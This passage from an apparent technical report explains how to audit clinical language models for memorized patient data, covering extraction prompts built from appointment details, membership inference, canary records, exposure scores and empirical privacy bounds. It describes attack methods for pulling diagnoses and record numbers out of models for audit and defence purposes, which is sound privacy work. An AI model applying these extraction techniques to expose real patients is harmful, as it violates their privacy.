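Two details of the method affect how reliable the scores are. The proportion of men and women differed noticeably between the patients with HIV inside and outside the training data, although within each set the patients with and without HIV were well matched. The automated judge, GPT-5, also made many mistakes. A human reader agreed with it on 85% of 300 outputs but rejected 19 of its 51 positive verdicts, mostly ones that relied on symptoms alone. The researchers then checked every symptom-only verdict by hand and reversed 890 of 1,084. An audit that relied on the judge alone would have counted hundreds of false disclosures, but the published scores use the corrected labels.

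### Copied text that reveals little

Ronaghi and colleagues also measured copying, counting a token as memorized if it fell within a run of 30 tokens that appeared in the patient's training notes. When prompted with public facts, the model copied 4.8% of its output on average, compared with 85.6% for the fullest prompt. With appointment details, 95.9% of outputs contained at least one copied run. Those outputs drew on an average of 2.81 of the patient's notes, even though the prompt described only the latest visit.

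Much of this text was harmless. In the outputs produced from appointment details, 36% of memorized tokens were template text, such as section headings and lines like "negative for chest pain". In the review of systems, a checklist of symptoms, the share was about 87.5%. Of all memorized passages, 45% appeared in more than one patient's notes, and 4.9% appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients.

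The figure of 95.9% therefore does not mean that the model exposed nearly every patient. A passage that occurs in 8,000 patients' notes would probably also match the notes of many patients the model had never seen, but the figure includes no comparison with such patients. The diagnosis scores do include one and are better evidence of a leak.

### How far the result carries over

The training recipe probably made the leak worse. The loss on held-out patients was lowest after the first pass, at 0.409, and rose to 0.447 by the third, while the loss on the training notes fell to 0.112. At these final losses, the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 89% in notes it had trained on and 64% in notes it had not. The researchers audited only this final version. Ustaomeroglu's experiments suggest that stopping after the first pass would have reduced memorization but not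 eliminated it.

The researchers also left names and birth dates in the notes. Removing them before training would have made those details much less useful for extracting a patient's record. The model received no chat training after it was trained on the notes. Such training might make a model less likely to continue a note word for word but more likely to answer a direct request for someone's diagnosis.

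Later training may not remove what a model has already memorized. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, tested this on Meditron, a medical model trained on clinical guidelines. Given the opening of a guideline, Meditron reproduced 50 consecutive tokens from the rest in 8.85% of cases before fine-tuning on medical exam questions and 7.90% afterward. The test used guidelines rather than patient notes, but the mechanism is not specific to guidelines.

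### Inpatient records at Yale

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System, one per patient. The models were Llama 3 and a medical version of it, each with eight billion weights. They received the history of the patient's illness and laboratory results and had to list the diagnoses. The researchers used LoRA for both models and stopped training once the loss on held-out records was no longer improving. After fine-tuning, Llama 3's first-choice diagnosis was right 54.8% of the time, up from 48.6%.

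To test memorization, the researchers gave each model the opening of a training record and checked whether its output contained 30 consecutive tokens from the rest of the record. With a 50-token opening, this happened for 2.29% of records with the fine-tuned Llama 3 and for none with the original model. With a 500-token opening, the figures were 28.17% and 7.24%. The original model had presumably never seen these records, so its 7.24% reflects stock phrasing and the long prompt. Fine-tuning therefore added about 21 percentage points to the rate for 500-token openings.

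The fine-tuned Llama 3 also reproduced 3,192 pieces of PHI across 10,000 outputs: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. This is not a count of exposed patients, because one output can contain several items and the researchers' definition of PHI covered the names of clinicians and hospitals as well as patients. The main results don't include a matching count for the original model, which would also sometimes guess an age correctly.

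The researchers then read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the source notes. They found 98 sensitive details outside the usual definition of PHI, including histories of substance use and family circumstances. They also found 30 items of PHI that their detection software had missed, but 23 of those were patients' genders, which are not on HIPAA's list of identifiers. The 98 sensitive details are more worrying for a hospital that relies on de-identification, because software that looks for names and dates would leave most of them in place.

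Early stopping did not prevent the memorization. In the medical model, memorization had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass, while the loss on held-out records kept improving until the seventh. At the seventh pass, 7.53% of records had a 30-token match, and by the tenth, 11.61% did.

Li and colleagues showed how readily a model continues a record when given its beginning. They did not specifically try to find the most an attacker could extract, so a determined attacker with the same information might extract more.

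### Models of coded records

Some medical models train on sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests, with no written notes. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) devised six tests for such models and tried them on EHRMamba2, which they had trained on MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified hospital records.

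The test most relevant to the HIV clause gave the model part of a patient's record without the codes for a sensitive condition, then sampled continuations to see whether the condition appeared. With only the patient's age, the AUROCs were 0.55 for infectious diseases, 0.62 for substance abuse and 0.60 for mental illness. With the first 50 codes of the record, they rose to between 0.72 and 0.75.

A higher score is not necessarily a leak, because a good medical model should make better predictions when it has more information. One record contained a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and more than 30% of the continuations included HIV, which a doctor might also have suspected. Another record described a 48-year-old who came to the emergency department with a history of falls. Alcohol abuse appeared in 31% of those continuations, although the prompt contained no clear clue to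 it.

To check whether the model had memorized a patient or was inferring from general patterns, the researchers changed the patient's age and ran the prompt again. If a small change makes the diagnosis disappear, the model may have memorized that patient's record. In the two cases they illustrate in detail, the predictions stayed the same across similar ages, which they interpret as a sign of general patterns. But the test can miss memorization, because a model might still match the other codes to a memorized record despite the wrong age. Ronaghi's comparison with matched outsiders tests for memorization more directly.

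The best reconstructions of whole records resembled Ronaghi's template text. They were mostly short sequences of routine laboratory tests, usually with normal results. Neither a close match to the original record nor a high count of copied tokens is a good measure of harm.

### Membership tests on clinical models

The hospital's attestation doesn't cover membership, but a regulator might still ask about it. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested Llemr, a model that answers questions about patients' records and was also trained on MIMIC-IV data. The researchers took 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from Llemr's training data and 10,000 from outside it, then used the probabilities Llemr gave to the answers to guess which pairs it had trained on.

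The attack reached an AUC of 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the question-answer pairs outside the training data, it correctly flagged 1.46% of the training pairs. In a sample with equal numbers of each, about 59% of the flagged pairs would come from the training data. Rewording the questions and answers made almost no difference, so an attacker would not need the exact text to get this weak signal.

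Tonekaboni and colleagues likewise found no statistically significant difference between patients inside and outside the training data. These findings are averages, however, and Knolle's results show that an average can hide a few very exposed patients. An audit that covers membership should report results for those patients separately.

### An early negative result

Early evidence on language models and patient notes was more reassuring. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, trained BERT on MIMIC-III, an older collection of de-identified intensive-care records. BERT is a language model that learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. The researchers put invented names where the real ones had been, then had BERT complete sentences stating that a named person was a patient with some condition.

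When Lehman and colleagues used the results to rank each patient's possible diagnoses, the AUC was 0.61. Ranking diagnoses by how common they were, without looking at the name, scored 0.93. These figures can't be compared with Ronaghi's 0.82 for HIV. Lehman and colleagues compared conditions for the same patient, so ranking common ones higher worked well. Ronaghi and colleagues compared patients for the same condition, and knowing how common a condition is doesn't help tell patients apart.

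The attempt may have failed because only 0.3% of sentences in the notes mentioned a patient's surname. The researchers therefore inserted the patient's name into every sentence and retrained the model, but the AUC stayed at about 0.62. They also could not reliably use BERT to identify which patients' names had appeared in its training data.

The researchers were careful not to generalize from this result. BERT is not designed to write passages of text, so they had to use a workaround to generate them. Of the generated sentences that named a patient, 23.5% also contained one of that patient's conditions, compared with 12.2% for a BERT not trained on the notes. They could not determine whether the model had memorized patients' conditions or had only learned more about which conditions were common. They warned that models like GPT-2, which generate text one word after another, might memorize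 more, and that larger models would probably increase the risk.

### Why the studies disagree

Model type explains part of the difference. Lehman's second experiment recovered little from BERT, a fill-in-the-blank model, even with plenty of repetition in training. A generative model learns to produce the next word of a record from the words before it, and an attacker uses it to do the same thing. Nemecek and colleagues cite earlier membership tests by Jagannatha and colleagues in which clinical fill-in-the-blank models leaked less than generative ones.

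But generative models also differ from one another. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned seven of them on 26,306 German discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. Patients' names appeared in the input text but not in the plans the models learned to write. The researchers then prompted each model with the 50 tokens just before a name. The fine-tuned models' most probable answers recovered between 1 and 40 names, and fine-tuning increased the number in only two of the seven. Szep and colleagues suspect that a model is more likely to memorize details that help with its task. A name doesn't help a model write a follow-up plan, whereas a model that must predict every word of a note, as Ronaghi's did, has to predict the names too.

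Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models on synthetic job-applicant files to give a number that a hidden rule computed from facts in the file. The models memorized almost nothing when the rule was easy to learn, but memorized the numbers when it was too hard. Medical record numbers are just as hard to work out from the rest of a note.

Repetition and identifiers probably also affect how much patient information can be extracted, although the studies differ in so many ways that the effect of each is hard to estimate. Ronaghi's model was trained on an average of 14 notes per patient, often with copied passages, and each note had the patient's name attached. Li's models were trained on one record per patient. EHRMamba2 and Llemr were trained on de-identified data, so an attacker could not start from a name.

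The evidence for the effect of attacker knowledge is clearer, because Ronaghi and colleagues varied what the attacker knew while keeping the model fixed. The model looked safe against someone with public facts but unsafe against someone with appointment details. Even a single letter can help an attacker. When Szep and colleagues added the first letter of each name to the prompt, the smallest Llama model recovered 25 names before fine-tuning and 91 after. Without that letter, it recovered one name both before and after.

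If the example hospital leaves names in the notes, Ronaghi's audit is the best guide, because the hospital's model and the audited one are both generative and train on several notes per patient. The audit does not test the record-number clause, because the researchers measured diagnoses and copied text but did not report how often the model gave a patient's record number. If the hospital removes the names first, the weaker results from de-identified data become more relevant.

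### Does the attacker need the model?

In MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, who worked on both Ronaghi's and Tonekaboni's studies, questions why someone who already has a dozen of a patient's laboratory results would attack a model to get more.

The objection is strong against some of these tests. Someone who can type the first 500 tokens of a hospital note probably has the rest of it, and someone with 50 codes from a patient's record already knows a great deal about that patient's health. Leaks under those conditions are evidence that the model has memorized something, but they add little to the practical risk.

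Appointment details are different because they contain no diagnosis. Ronaghi and colleagues point out that a billing clerk, a member of the patient's household or anyone who sees an appointment reminder could know them. A controlling partner who knew the date and place of a visit could use them to get the model to reveal a past abortion that the patient had kept private.

A leak may not require an attacker. Suppose one of the example hospital's patients later visits a partner hospital, where a doctor uses the model to draft a note. The doctor enters the patient's name, date of birth and visit date, which go at the top of any note. The model could then add an HIV diagnosis from the first hospital's records, and the doctor might take it for an error or, worse, leave it in the new note.

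An audit should start from who will be able to use the model and what they are likely to know about patients. This fits HIPAA's focus on anticipated recipients, such as staff at a partner hospital, who will routinely have appointment details. Publishing the weights would also give access to patients' relatives, employers and former partners, so the audit would have to cover what they know.

The hospital should report an attacker's success separately for each level of knowledge and compare it with the same attacker's success on patients outside the training data. An average across levels would hide the problem, and Ronaghi's model would have passed an audit that used only public facts. Even at the right level, some risk would remain after finding no leaks in a sample, and its size would depend on the number of patients and queries tested.

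## How much a failed extraction attempt proves

Suppose the example hospital draws 300 of its 10,000 patients at random. Its testers give the model each patient's name, date of birth and last visit date, and never get a correct record number back. This result puts an upper limit on the share of patients on whom the same attack could work, but the limit is higher than the hospital might expect. It does not establish that the model has nothing to leak.

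### The limit after zero leaks

Assume for now that the attack either works on a patient or doesn't, however often the testers repeat it. If it works on a share $p$ of patients, a randomly chosen patient passes the test with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independently chosen patients all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have been only 5% likely:

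$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For 300 patients the limit is 1%, so the attack might still work on 100 of the hospital's 10,000 patients. If only 50 patients were vulnerable, a sample of 300 would include none of them about 22% of the time, and if only ten were vulnerable, about 74% of the time.

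Health regulators call this calculation the "rule of three". According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they require it when a particular side effect never appears in a drug trial. The article warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The hospital should therefore present 1% as a rate it cannot exclude, since a model with no vulnerable patients would have produced the same result.

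The rule also applies to subgroups, but each needs its own sample. A random sample of 300 patients would include about three with HIV. For a sample of three, the exact formula gives a limit of 63%, so the hospital would have learned almost nothing about patients with HIV. It has only 100 such patients, so it could test them all.

Larger samples lower the limit slowly, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 patients. If exactly one of the 10,000 patients were vulnerable, a sample would need 9,500 of them to have a 95% chance of including that person, so a hospital that wants to make a promise to every patient may as well test them all.

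### Why ten notes are not ten trials

The formula requires independent trials, but notes from one patient are not independent. They share a name, a history and often whole paragraphs that clinicians have copied forward, so a model that has memorized one note has probably memorized others from the same patient.

Suppose the testers try 300 notes, but the notes come from only 30 patients. If a patient's ten notes always leak or stay hidden together, the audit amounts to 30 trials and the limit is about 10%. In less extreme cases, a standard correction gives the effective number of trials as

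$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of notes per patient and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for two notes from the same patient. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 notes are worth about 55 trials, and the limit is 5.5%.

Sampling one note from each of 300 patients makes the trials independent, but the result puts an upper bound on the share of notes that leak, not the share of patients affected. One percent of the hospital's 100,000 notes is 1,000 notes, which could belong to as few as 100 patients or as many as 1,000. To bound the share of patients, the testers should sample patients, try all of each patient's notes, and count a patient as one leak if any attempt succeeds.

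### Testing everyone with the wrong attack

Testing all 10,000 patients removes the sampling error. *Missing data as data* illustrates the advantage with a city where 99% of residents report no burglaries. If they answer truthfully, burglary there is at least rare. An audit similarly depends on the attack finding the leaks that exist. When a drug is claimed to have caused no serious harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it.

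If an attack finds only a fraction $s$ of the patients whom a better attack would expose, the limit from a random sample rises from $3/n$ to $3/(sn)$. An attack that finds half of them raises the hospital's limit from 1% to 2%. The hospital doesn't know $s$, and testing every patient wouldn't reveal it. If the model never continues the attack's prompt format with a record number, the attack could miss all 10,000 patients.

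An extraction test that uses one prompt and one model version can miss half of the text that could be extracted. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2024) tested open models called Pythia on passages from their training data, and counted a passage as extracted if any of several prompts or model versions produced it. Minor changes to the prompt yielded over 20% more text. Using several sizes or training stages of the model yielded up to 1.5 times as much, and combining the approaches yielded up to twice as much. Longer prompts worked better on average, but some passages came out only with a shorter prompt, and others only from a smaller or earlier model. This is another reason for the example hospital to assess version 1.1 together with version 1.0.

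### The Osler release check

*Osler* (Balachandran, 2026) describes two open-weight medical models that choose among listed options, such as whether a discharge summary supports a diagnosis. About 35% of the training corpus came from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified hospital records. Balachandran tested the smaller model, Osler-4B, by giving a text-generating version of it the first 128 tokens of each of 300 discharge notes and checking whether it continued any of them word for word. The longest match was a single token.

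If the notes came from 300 different patients and were a random sample of those used in training, the 95% limit is again 1%. It would be higher if some patients contributed several notes. Balachandran calls the audit a "bounded empirical release check" and not a formal guarantee, which is fair.

The one-token maximum is a reason for caution because discharge notes follow templates, so a competent text generator should sometimes get several tokens in a row right without having memorized anything. Osler-4B learned to score options during fine-tuning, and it may write poor discharge notes. The test also compared tokens position by position, so one extra word near the start could have hidden a copied sentence. A positive control would help settle the matter. Testers could train a copy of the model on a few notes until it must have memorized them, then check whether the attack recovers them.

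The larger model, Osler-9B, lacks the component that generates text, so it cannot recite a note. It can still take a yes-or-no question and give the probability that the answer is yes. If the example hospital built such a model from notes containing names, a user could enter a patient's name and ask whether that person has HIV. Removing text generation would meet the hospital's record-number clause but leave the HIV clause untested.

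### One attempt and a thousand attempts

Greedy decoding always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so an attack either works on a patient or fails. With random sampling, the same prompt can produce a secret on one try and not on another. A secret that appears on average once in 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 tries.

A single greedy attempt may miss a passage that the model has memorized. Hayes and colleagues showed this with a 50-token passage from the training data of a Pythia model. The first 36 tokens were each the model's top choice, but the next one ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different token and never returned to the passage. Random sampling produced the complete passage 16.2% of the time, so an attacker would need about six tries on average.

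Probabilistic extraction counts a passage as $(n,p)$-discoverable if $n$ attempts produce it at least once with probability $p$ or more. Among 10,000 emails used to train a mid-sized Pythia model, greedy decoding extracted 1.3%, while the highest rate with repeated random sampling was 9.04%. However, random sampling needed more than 17 attempts to match the greedy rate when only emails with at least an even chance of appearing were counted, so an interface with a strict query limit may leak less than a greedy test suggests.

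The example hospital's clause allows a 1% chance of disclosure over 1,000 queries about a patient, or about 1 in 100,000 per answer. If one patient's number appeared at ten times that rate, an audit that sent 1,000 queries about this patient would still find nothing about 90% of the time. By the rule of three, testers who only read answers would need about 300,000 with no disclosure to support the limit for a single patient, and three billion for all 10,000. A lucky guess would also probably spoil a test that large. Even in the audit of 300 patients with 1,000 queries each, a model that gave random six-digit numbers would have a 26% chance of getting at least one right.

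Hayes and colleagues avoid most of this work by calculating the probability directly. The testers give the model the prompt followed by the correct text, read off the probability of each correct token, and multiply these probabilities together. One pass through the model replaces thousands of generated answers. For 250 passages, the calculated probabilities matched how often the correct text appeared when the researchers generated 1,000 answers for each. The hospital has its model's weights, so it could calculate the probability of every patient's record number in 10,000 passes per prompt.

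The calculation covers only the exact text, immediately after the chosen prompt. A real answer might give the record number after a sentence of introduction, which the clause also covers. For longer passages, the calculation also misses close variants, whose combined probability can be substantial. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence from *The Great Gatsby* that one model continued exactly 14.3% of the time. The exact version and two close variants together had a probability of 35.8%. The paper's method searches for high-probability variants and adds up their probabilities, which gives a guaranteed minimum for the risk and takes about as much computation as generating 20 answers.

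Near matches are less useful for the hospital's two clauses. A record number with one wrong digit belongs to someone else or to nobody, and "HIV positive" may differ from "HIV negative" by a single token.

### Why membership tests cannot replace extraction tests

Membership inference takes fewer resources than extraction, and a developer might offer a weak membership inference result as evidence that the model has memorized little. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) argues that the two tests measure different things. A membership test looks for a difference that training made, such as a rise in a text's probability, while an extraction attack succeeds if the final probability is high, whatever it was before training.

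A model might produce a stock phrase 50% of the time without seeing a particular note and 55% of the time after training on it. That change is too small for a membership test to detect reliably, yet an attacker gets the phrase in about two tries. Training might also raise the probability of a record number from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000. That hundredfold rise is strong evidence of training, but an attacker needs about 10,000 tries to see the number.

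The stock phrase is harmless, which limits what this argument proves about patient records. A random record number becomes easy to extract only if its probability rises enormously, and a membership test aimed at those six digits should detect that rise. The formal proof by Liu and colleagues, which makes the same point about differential privacy, is similarly limited because it holds at every privacy level only for text that already had more than a one-in-three chance of being guessed.

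Membership tests seldom target the six digits, though. They usually score a whole document, where hundreds of ordinary words can mask the effect of one memorized number. Balachandran's membership test scored the probability of the correct option, so it could not have detected a memorized sentence. Balachandran had set a limit of 0.05 on the rise in AUC over the untrained base model. Osler-9B passed with a rise of 0.047, but the 95% interval ran from 0.032 to 0.063, so the true rise could exceed the limit.

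Liu and colleagues also compared membership risk and extraction risk in a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on company emails. Membership scores based on the model's raw confidence correlated fairly well with extraction risk. Scores that adjusted for how predictable the text was to begin with correlated less well. The most accurate membership test had the weakest correlation, so a more accurate membership test can be a worse guide to extraction risk.

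### Counting the queries an attacker needs

Liu and colleagues propose a standard that applies to extraction directly. An interface is $(l,b)$-inextractable for a protected set of text if an attacker needs at least $2^b$ queries, on average, to obtain any protected sequence of $l$ tokens. If $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability that one query produces such a sequence, then

$$b = -\log_2 p_{\max}.$$

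Each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. For a six-token record number, the example hospital's limit of 1 in 100,000 per answer corresponds to $b \approx 16.6$, and blind guessing corresponds to about 19.9. The clause therefore allows a leak of about 3.3 bits, which makes a correct answer ten times as likely as with blind guessing. The definition uses the most extractable sequence, so one badly exposed patient lowers $b$ even when the average is good.

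The standard is meaningful if the hospital protects only record numbers. If it protected every six-token sequence in its notes, the model would fail as soon as it wrote a common phrase such as "no known drug allergies". The definition assumes that the attacker wants a particular patient's number. For an attacker who would accept any of the 10,000 numbers, the guarantee falls by $\log_2 10{,}000$, or 13.3 bits. One answer could then have up to a 10% chance of containing some patient's number, compared with 1% for a random guess.

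To calculate $b$, the testers need to know which settings an attacker would use. Many interfaces let users restrict the model to its $k$ most probable tokens, or raise the temperature, which makes the probabilities more equal. Liu and colleagues cover all such settings by using the rank of each correct token. If the correct token ranks third, two others are at least as probable, so no choice of $k$ or temperature can raise its probability above one third. An attacker could come close to one third by setting $k$ to 3 and the temperature very high. For a sequence whose tokens have ranks $r_1, \dots, r_l$, the chance of extracting it in $n$ attempts is therefore at most

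$$1-\left(1-\prod_{t=1}^{l}\frac{1}{r_t}\right)^n.$$

If the six digits of a record number rank 1, 1, 2, 1, 3 and 1 among the model's predictions, a single attempt has at most a one-in-six chance of success.

This limit is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes the attacker can pick the best setting for every token, which requires knowing the answer. It is too pessimistic to be useful for record numbers. A model that had learned nothing about a patient's number would rank the ten possible digits at random, and the formula would typically give a probability of about 1 in 9,000. The true probability is 1 in 1,000,000, so the model would appear to miss the hospital's target of 1 in 100,000 when it actually meets it. The hospital would do better to fix its interface settings and calculate the probability under those.

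The limit also doesn't cover every prompt. Liu and colleagues calculate the ranks with all of the original preceding text as the prompt because this worked best in their experiments. In one comparison on 200 email passages, it did better than shorter extracts, prompts optimized by computer and a known trick that makes the model repeat a word. That is an experimental finding, and the proof doesn't rule out a different prompt doing better. In tests by More and colleagues, shorter prompts sometimes succeeded where longer ones failed. With a chat model, a direct question might also work better than the opening of a note.

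### Leaks that an average hides

An average risk of 1% across a hospital's 10,000 patients could mean that each patient faces a 1% risk, or that 100 are certain to be exposed and the rest are safe. The membership tests by Knolle and colleagues followed the second pattern, and underrepresented groups faced a disproportionately high risk. The researchers left open whether the pattern extends to other attacks. According to the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2026), they want developers to assess each patient's risk before releasing a model.

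In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) looked for a similar pattern in text generated by Pythia models. A simple classifier that used only the words in each document, without querying the model, distinguished training documents from others with an aggregate AUC of 0.65. Adding the model's output raised the AUC by 0.009, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Maricato then took 500 training documents that contained a real email address or telephone number, gave the largest model the text just before it, and generated 32 continuations of each. A document counted as leaking if the model produced the exact address or number after that text but not after text from an unrelated document. By this test, 83 of the 500 (16.6%) leaked. This overall rate averages two quite different risks, 35.8% in computer code and 12.1% in prose.

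The two tests used different documents, so the experiment doesn't show that the same records looked safe by one measure and leaked by the other. The comparison with unrelated text also doesn't rule out guessing from context. A model might work out an email address from a person's name and employer in the preceding lines, and the unrelated text would lack those clues. Telephone numbers are much harder to infer, and 9.5% of those leaked too. A hospital's record numbers are similarly hard to infer.

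Maricato concludes that audits should report extraction for each document, broken down by document type. A hospital should instead report it for each patient, because several leaked notes may expose only one person. It could still break the results down by type of note, because a form with a record number in its header may leak far more than a progress note.

### What an audit report must state

A regulator can interpret a clean audit only if the report gives enough detail to calculate the remaining risk and to repeat the attack. It should state:

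- the exact model version, the kind of access the testers had, and the settings of the interface
- how the testers chose the patients, how many patients and notes they tested, and how many patients belonged to each sensitive group
- what the attacker knew about each patient, the wording of every prompt, and the number of queries per patient
- what counted as a leak, who or what judged the answers, and how often that judge was wrong
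- the number of patients exposed, with its 95% upper limit, and the highest risk found for any single patient
- the results of the same attack on patients outside the training data, and on a model known to have memorized some records
- which attacks the testers did not try.

For the example hospital, a usable summary of a clean result might read:

Testers sent version 1.0 of the model 1,000 queries about each of 300 patients drawn at random from the 10,000 in the training data. The queries used five prompt formats and included the patient's name, date of birth and last visit date. No answer contained the patient's record number. With 95% confidence, the same queries about all 10,000 patients would reveal the record numbers of at most about 100 of them, or 1%. The test did not cover HIV status, other prompts or access to the model's weights. It was also too small to show that each patient's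 risk is below 1%.

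## Planted test records

In an audit that uses real patients' records, the model may infer a correct answer from the rest of the prompt, and the testers seldom know how likely it was to guess right. The hospital can avoid both problems by adding canaries, artificial records with randomly chosen details, to its training data. Nothing else in the notes can reveal those details, and the hospital knows the exact odds of guessing them. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) set out the procedure that later canary tests build on.

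### How a canary test works

The example hospital could invent 1,000 patients, each with a name, a date of birth, a visit history and a random six-digit record number, and flip a coin for each one. If the coin lands heads, the hospital writes ten notes about that patient and mixes them into the training data; otherwise, it leaves the patient out. After training, it gives the model the opening of a note about each invented patient and measures the probability the model assigns to that patient's record number. The coin flips make the two groups alike in everything except training. If the model assigns higher probability to the correct numbers than to other numbers only for the planted patients, it must have memorized those numbers.

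Carlini and colleagues recommend planting some canaries once and others tens, hundreds or thousands of times, because real secrets also recur. They also recommend training with exactly the same settings as the final model. In one comparison, two models reached nearly the same accuracy, but one memorized its canary far more strongly, and the researchers could extract that canary after planting nine copies.

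In the first experiment in "The Secret Sharer" (Carlini et al., 2019), researchers hid one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", in five megabytes of financial news and trained a model on the text. The model had only about 600,000 weights, too few to store the whole text, and the researchers stopped training when the loss on held-out text was lowest. When they typed the sentence up to the first two to four digits of the number, the model completed the rest.

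### Exposure

A model can memorize part of a secret without completing it on request. To measure this, Carlini and colleagues list every value the secret could have had, order the list from most to least probable according to the model, and find the rank of the true value. If there are $|R|$ possible values, the canary's exposure in bits is

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank}).$$

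A six-digit record number has a million possible values, so its exposure reaches a maximum of about 19.9 bits when the model ranks the true number first. At rank 1,000, the exposure is about 10 bits. If the model has learned nothing about the number, it will typically rank near the middle of the list, which gives an exposure of about 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when trying candidates in the model's order.

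The experiments in *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) used almost the same secret, the words "My ID is:" followed by a random six-digit number. The training data contained 20 copies of each of ten such canaries, and the paper gives the highest exposure among the ten. That figure needs a higher baseline than 1 bit because, in a model that had learned nothing, the highest exposure would average about 4 bits among ten canaries and almost 10 bits among 500. The hospital can check whether a high exposure is due to chance by comparing its planted canaries with a similar number of held-back ones.

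Exposure does not measure how often the model will write the secret. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) therefore measures recovery separately. In one of Carlini's tests, the planted nine-digit number ranked first out of a billion, yet the model's most probable first digit was wrong. Suppose a record number has a probability of 2 in a million and all the others are less likely. Its exposure is the maximum of 19.9 bits, but 1,000 queries would have about a 0.2% chance of revealing it, well within the hospital's 1% limit. In a different case, a number could rank second, with an exposure of 18.9 bits, and still appear in 40% of answers.

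Exposure is most useful for an interface that returns token probabilities, because an attacker can use them to rank the candidates too. For a text-only interface, the hospital should also calculate the probability of each planted number directly. The hospital can learn little from exposure about a yes-or-no secret such as HIV status, because the score cannot exceed one bit.

The amount of training data also matters. Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, Google's system for suggesting the next words of an email, by planting random word sequences, or canaries, among a billion others. Rare canaries had negligible exposure, and even 10,000 copies raised it to only about 10 bits, too little for their methods to extract the canary. A translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorized a canary that appeared four times. The example hospital's 100,000 notes are much closer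 in number to those sentence pairs, so a reassuring result from a system like Smart Compose would be weak evidence about the hospital's model.

### From hit rates to an empirical epsilon

To summarize results across many canaries, testers can choose a score threshold and guess that every canary above it was in the training data. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of planted canaries above the threshold, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of held-back canaries above it.

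These two rates give a result on the scale of differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the probability of any training outcome. If the limit is epsilon ($\varepsilon$), and ignoring the small allowance called delta, testers can be at most $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely to flag a record when it is in the training data as when it is not. Rearranging gives

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}.$$

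If the testers flag 20% of planted canaries and 1% of held-back ones, the empirical epsilon is ln(0.20/0.01), or about 3.0. This is a lower bound on the training's actual epsilon, so if the measured rates were exact, a claim that the training has an epsilon of 2 would be false.

The measured true and false positive rates are only estimates, and the false positive rate is especially uncertain because it rests on few cases. Suppose the testers flag 200 of 1,000 planted canaries and 10 of 1,000 held-back ones. With 95% confidence, the true positive rate is at least 17.6% and the false positive rate is at most 1.8%, which lowers the bound from 3.0 to about 2.3. If they instead flag 20 of 100 planted canaries and one of 100 held-back ones, the measured rates are the same, but the bound is only 0.8.

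This calculation also assumes that the canaries are independent. That is doubtful if one model was trained on all of them, because training on one canary may change how the model scores another. Auditors used to avoid this problem by training hundreds of models, some with the canary and some without, but few hospitals could afford to do that with a language model.

### Auditing with one training run

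Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, proved that a single run can be enough. Their procedure uses the same coin flips as the hospital's test. After training, the auditor guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and may abstain on the rest. If the training satisfies differential privacy with a given epsilon, and delta is zero, the number of correct guesses can be no better than if each guess were right independently with probability

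$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

If a coin flip decides whether each planted record goes into the training data, differential privacy limits how often an auditor can correctly guess the result from the model. The limit is 50% at an epsilon of 0, the same as chance, and about 73% at an epsilon of 1. An auditor who does significantly better than 73% has shown that the true epsilon is above 1.

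Suppose the hospital's testers guess about the 100 invented patients with the highest scores and the 100 with the lowest, and get 160 of the 200 right. This 80% success rate corresponds to an epsilon of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. Allowing for chance at 95% confidence lowers the bound to about 1.1.

The number of guesses limits how large a leak the test can demonstrate. Testers who made 100 guesses and got every one right could show only that epsilon is at least 3.5. Perfect guesses on all 1,000 invented patients would raise that to about 5.8, and demonstrating an epsilon of 8 would take roughly 9,000. A low result may therefore be due to too few guesses, so an audit report should state the highest value the test could have produced.

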